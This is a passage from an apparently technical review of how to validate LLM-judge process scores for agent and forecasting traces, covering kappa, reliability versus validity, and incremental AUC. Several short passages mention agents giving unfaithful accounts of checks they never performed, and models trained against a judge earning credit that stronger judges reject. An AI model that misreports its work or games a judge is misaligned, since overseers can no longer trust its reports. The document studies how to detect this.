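Another option is to have models label the traces first. In *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), two language models independently labelled 1,821 traces, and a human expert settled their conflicts over any failure that at least one model had marked as central. This saves a lot of human work, but the expert may never notice a failure that both models missed. Having people label a random sample from scratch would show how often that happens.

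Once the human labels are settled, an LLM judge can label thousands more traces. It should use the same written categories as the annotators and see only what they saw. For each criterion, the evaluator then compares the judge's labels with human labels on traces that weren't used to write the judge's instructions. A judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other can replace an extra annotator. But if people barely agree on a criterion, matching their rate of agreement doesn't make the judge's labels trustworthy.

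### Why 85% agreement can be mediocre

Suppose two people label 100 steps as flawed or sound.

| | Second rater: flawed | Second rater: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: flawed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| First rater: sound | 7 | 75 | 82 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

They agree on 85 steps, which sounds good. But most steps are sound, so two people who marked flaws at random would also agree most of the time. If the first marked 18% of steps as flawed and the second marked 17%, their expected agreement would be

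$$p_e = 0.18 \times 0.17 + 0.82 \times 0.83 = 0.711.$$

*Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered. With observed agreement $p_o = 0.85$,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.711}{1 - 0.711} \approx 0.48.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The 0.48 is consistent with the raw counts. At least one rater saw a flaw in 25 steps, but both saw one in only 10 of those. If the second rater had called every step sound without reading any of them, the two would still have agreed on 82 steps, but kappa would have been 0.

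*Fleiss' kappa* applies the same idea to three or more raters. Kappa values from different studies can't be compared exactly, because they depend on how common each label is and how many labels the raters can choose from.

### Which judgments people agree on

The table gives the main agreement figures. Only the first two rows come from forecasting.

| Judgment | Raters | Kappa | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
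| Sixty reasoning patterns, each scored 0 to 2 | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | .59 | *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* |
| Usefulness of a rationale, 1 to 5 | Pairs of forecasters | .24 | *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* |
| Decisive error, customer-service traces | Three annotators | .91 | Qi and colleagues |
| Decisive error, coding traces | Three annotators | .67 | Qi and colleagues |
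| Decisive error, coding traces | Two of the study's authors | .73 | Li and colleagues, *CodeTracer* |
| Whether a step is an error | Three annotators | .54 | Qi and colleagues |
| What the decisive error contradicted (instructions, earlier events or the same step) | Three annotators | .41 and .38 | Qi and colleagues |
| What became of an error | Three annotators | .38 | Qi and colleagues |

Annotators agreed most on where a failed run went wrong when they knew how it had failed. They agreed less on whether a step was an error, and less still on how to classify an error or what happened to it afterward. They agreed least on how useful a rationale was overall. Grading a forecaster's work involves many of the harder judgments, because the annotator shouldn't know the outcome and has no single failure to explain.

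Even the high agreement figures need some adjustment. Qi and colleagues started with 110 coding traces but kept only the 86 on which at least two of the three annotators chose the same step. On those 86, pairs of annotators agreed 67% of the time. Including the 24 discarded traces, on which no two annotators agreed, lowers this to 52%. Li and colleagues had a second person label only 15% of their traces, and all the annotators had co-written the paper and had access to the reference solution. BenchTrace reports a kappa of .54, but for judging whether an agent had avoided a known failure, not for finding errors.

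The kappa of .59 between GPT-4o and Gemini may also overstate their agreement if, as seems likely, it pools all sixty patterns. If the two models independently marked one pattern in a random 90% of rationales and another in a random 10%, they would agree on 82% of the marks. Their pooled kappa would be .64 because they agreed on which pattern was common, although neither could tell which rationales contained either pattern. Calculating a separate kappa for each pattern avoids this problem.

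The comparison with human forecasters, at .24, does not compare models and people fairly, because the models looked for specific patterns while the people gave one overall rating. When the researchers reduced the human scale to two categories, kappa fell to .12, even though the raters agreed 69% of the time.

In *Better Together* (2019), Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues tested the intelligence tradecraft standards for analysis. Fifteen raters used a rubric based on ICD 203 to score 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Individual ratings were unreliable despite training, but averages over several raters were much more reliable. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters for each report.

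A standard formula shows why averaging helps. If the ratings of two people correlate at $r$, the reliability of an average over $k$ people is

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

The forecasters' usefulness ratings correlated at .33 between raters. Averaging three raters' scores would give a reliability of about .60, and averaging eleven would give about .84.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

*Reliability* means that different raters, or repeated ratings, give similar scores. *Validity* means that the scores track what they are supposed to measure. Scores can be reliable without being valid. For example, each rationale had about eleven usefulness ratings on average, so the averages should have been fairly reliable, but they correlated only .07 with the accuracy of the forecast. Correcting for the remaining noise would raise that to about .08, so adding more raters would have made the averages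 more precise but hardly any better at predicting accuracy.

The raters did prefer similar kinds of reasoning. A model could predict their average ratings from the reasoning patterns and the length of the rationale, with a correlation of .74. They liked long explanations full of facts, as the earlier comparison with accuracy showed. Raters who prefer the same form of writing will agree with each other, and an LLM judge that learns from their ratings will agree with them too.

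An evaluator therefore needs to check a process score against something other than the raters' opinions. The score should also outperform the information the evaluator already has.

### What a process score adds to outcome and cost

*Incremental validity* is what a score predicts beyond measures already available. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on agents that write software tests, not on forecasters. An agent received a buggy program and had to write a test that would fail on that program and pass once the bug was fixed. It could run its test on the buggy program but never saw the fix.

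After the agent submitted its test, the researchers ran it on the faulty program, which gave the visible outcome. For a hidden check, they then ran it twice with the real fix and once with an unrelated change. A test succeeded only if it passed both times with the fix and still failed with the unrelated change. Neither the agent nor the judge saw these results. The hidden check serves the same role as an event's eventual outcome in forecasting.

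Three small Qwen3 models produced 1,255 traces on 158 tasks. In 722 of them, the submitted test ran and failed on the faulty program, as it should, but only 208 of those tests passed the hidden check. Most failed for a reason unrelated to the bug, so a process score could add a lot of information beyond the visible outcome.

A judge rated each trace from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the process score was the average. The researchers measured how well different sets of information predicted success, using the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the probability that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The value of the process score $S$ is the gain from adding it to the visible outcome $T$ and the cost $C$ (tokens, time and number of turns):

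$$\Delta = \text{AUC}(T, C, S) - \text{AUC}(T, C).$$

Outcome and cost alone reached 0.826. The table's last column shows how much the score added when the evaluator also had eight simple facts about the agent's behaviour, such as how many files it read and how often it ran its test.

| Judge | Score alone | Added to outcome and cost | Added when behaviour is also known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.642 | +0.014 | +0.010 |
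| Qwen3-8B | 0.676 | +0.020 | +0.006 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.665 | +0.023 | +0.008 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning first | 0.700 | +0.018 | +0.010 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.728 | +0.050 | +0.020 |

Every judge's score predicted success better than chance, so they would all have looked useful in a study that reported only the first column. After accounting for outcome and cost, only the largest judge's contribution was clearly above zero, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.095. It also beat each of the other judges in direct comparisons, by 0.027 to 0.036. But most of its contribution disappeared once the behaviour counts were included, so a developer could get much of the benefit by logging and counting those behaviours. The remaining contribution was 0.020, with an interval that just reached zero.

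### Why the largest judge did better

Yan and colleagues think that reading a trace well requires a model of a certain capacity. Letting the 14-billion-parameter judge reason before scoring improved its standalone AUC but not what it added beyond the outcome and cost. Random variation doesn't explain the result either. The ordinary 14-billion-parameter judge's scores had a reliability of 0.88 across three runs with some randomness, while the 32-billion-parameter judge had a reliability of 0.81 but added more than twice as much. The smaller judge was apparently giving consistent scores to things that the outcome and cost already showed.

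Size only partly explains how much a judge adds. In a further test, Gemma-3-27B, from another model family, added 0.049, almost as much as the largest judge. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time, added 0.010. Yan and colleagues don't claim to know where the threshold lies or whether an even larger judge would add more.

The judges' contribution also differed greatly between agents. The largest judge added 0.110 on traces from the weakest agent, but only 0.020 and 0.012 on traces from the other two, where the intervals include zero. The weakest agent's traces left more room for improvement because outcome and cost predicted its success poorly (0.652, compared with 0.862 and 0.836 for the others). Two of the seven software projects accounted for 91% of the successes. When the researchers held out tasks instead of whole projects, the contribution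 fell from 0.050 to 0.031.

It is also unclear how much of the score came from the agent's steps, because the judge's input included the submitted test as well as the trace. The best criterion, specificity, had an AUC of 0.753 on its own. Recovery, the only criterion that didn't overlap with the definition of success, had an AUC of 0.517, close to guessing. The judge's scores may have depended mostly on the finished test. Running the judge on the test alone would show how much the steps contributed.

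### What happened when the judge knew the outcome

The researchers also told the largest judge the visible outcome. Its standalone AUC rose from 0.728 to 0.831, which looks like a great improvement in judgment. But every success was among the 722 tests that ran and failed on the faulty program. Of the 1,047 unsuccessful traces, 533 were outside that group and 514 inside it, so a judge that merely repeated the visible outcome would have an AUC of

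$$\frac{533 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 514}{1047} \approx 0.75,$$

counting ties as half. That is better than the largest judge managed by reading the traces.

The informed judge's score added 0.056 beyond outcome and cost, and the uninformed judge's added 0.050. Nearly all of the informed judge's apparent improvement came from repeating information the evaluator already had. Showing the judge the real fix instead of the outcome changed its AUC by only 0.016, which could be chance.

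The same mistake is easy to make in forecasting, because the judge's training data may include the event even if the result is left out of its prompt. If the judge then gives higher marks to rationales that predicted the correct outcome, its marks will correlate with Brier scores, and that correlation would look like proof that the rubric measures good reasoning.

### Running the test on forecasts

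For forecasts, the baseline should include the stated probability, the market price if there is one, and simple facts such as the number of searches. Once the outcomes are known, the evaluator checks whether adding the process score to this baseline predicts accuracy better. Because an event happens only once and can go against a good forecast, this test needs more data than the software study's hidden check, which gave the same result every time the researchers repeated it.

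Suppose a process score has a correlation of 0.1 with accuracy after accounting for the baseline. An 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% level requires about

$$N \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.1^2} = 784$$

independent questions. That is a large study but not an impossible one, and an evaluator can reuse the traces to test several rubrics.

The software study also suggests that such a score is more useful for rejecting weak attempts than for choosing the best one. When the researchers used their predictions to reject half of the traces, they kept 97.1% of the successful ones if the predictions included the process score, and 93.3% if they didn't. The score barely helped them choose the best of several attempts at the same task. Similarly, the explanation markers for human forecasters were better at identifying weak forecasts than the best ones.

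### Rubrics that reward form

A rubric that gives credit for considering a competing scenario may reward anyone who writes a paragraph about one. Still, a mistake may do less damage in a well-organized argument. Do and colleagues looked at about fifty grade-school solutions that contained an invalid step. Those in which every step was still relevant and coherent reached the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 24% for the rest, though the difference is uncertain with so few solutions.

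The problem arises when a judge credits an agent for describing a check that the agent didn't perform. Yan and colleagues came close to testing this by hiding all the agent's tool results and leaving only its own account. The largest judge's AUC barely changed, falling from 0.728 to 0.718. The 14-billion-parameter judge's AUC fell by 0.047 on the traces that both judges could score.

The largest judge's result may mean that the agents described their work accurately, so the judge didn't need the tool results. More worryingly, the judge may have relied on the agents' descriptions even when it had the tool results. Since written reasoning can be unfaithful, an evaluator shouldn't assume that the descriptions were accurate. A direct test would add a false sentence, such as "I confirmed that this price falls inside the window", to a trace in which the agent never checked the price. If the mark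 goes up, the judge is giving credit for an unsupported claim.

Scoring each criterion separately also helps. The judge in the software study gave five ratings and an overall mark out of 100, and the average of the five ratings predicted success better than the overall mark did (0.728 against 0.705). Separate scores also let an evaluator find and remove a criterion that rewards only presentation.

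### Tests that a process score should pass

The tests below are roughly in order of the resources they require. The first few need only a sample of traces, while the last two need outcomes or a training run.

| Test | Who ran it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Do independent raters agree, with ambiguous traces included? | Qi and colleagues, though they left out the ambiguous coding traces | Kappa is low even though raw agreement is high |
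| Do the marks survive changes to the prompt? | *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* | Marks change a lot. GPT-4o gave the same mark 82% to 95% of the time across six variations, but only 60% when it scored patterns one at a time |
| Do the marks depend on later steps? | Do and colleagues | A step gets a different mark when the judge can read ahead |
| Do the marks depend on the outcome? | Yan and colleagues | The score predicts success much better once the judge knows the result |
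| Does the judge use the evidence or only the agent's account of it? | Yan and colleagues, in part | Marks stay the same when the evidence no longer supports the account |
| Does the score add to what the evaluator already knows? | Yan and colleagues | It predicts success alone but adds nothing to outcome, cost and simple counts |
| Does it still measure quality after a model trains on it? | Mahmoud and colleagues | The training judge increasingly gives credit that stronger judges reject |
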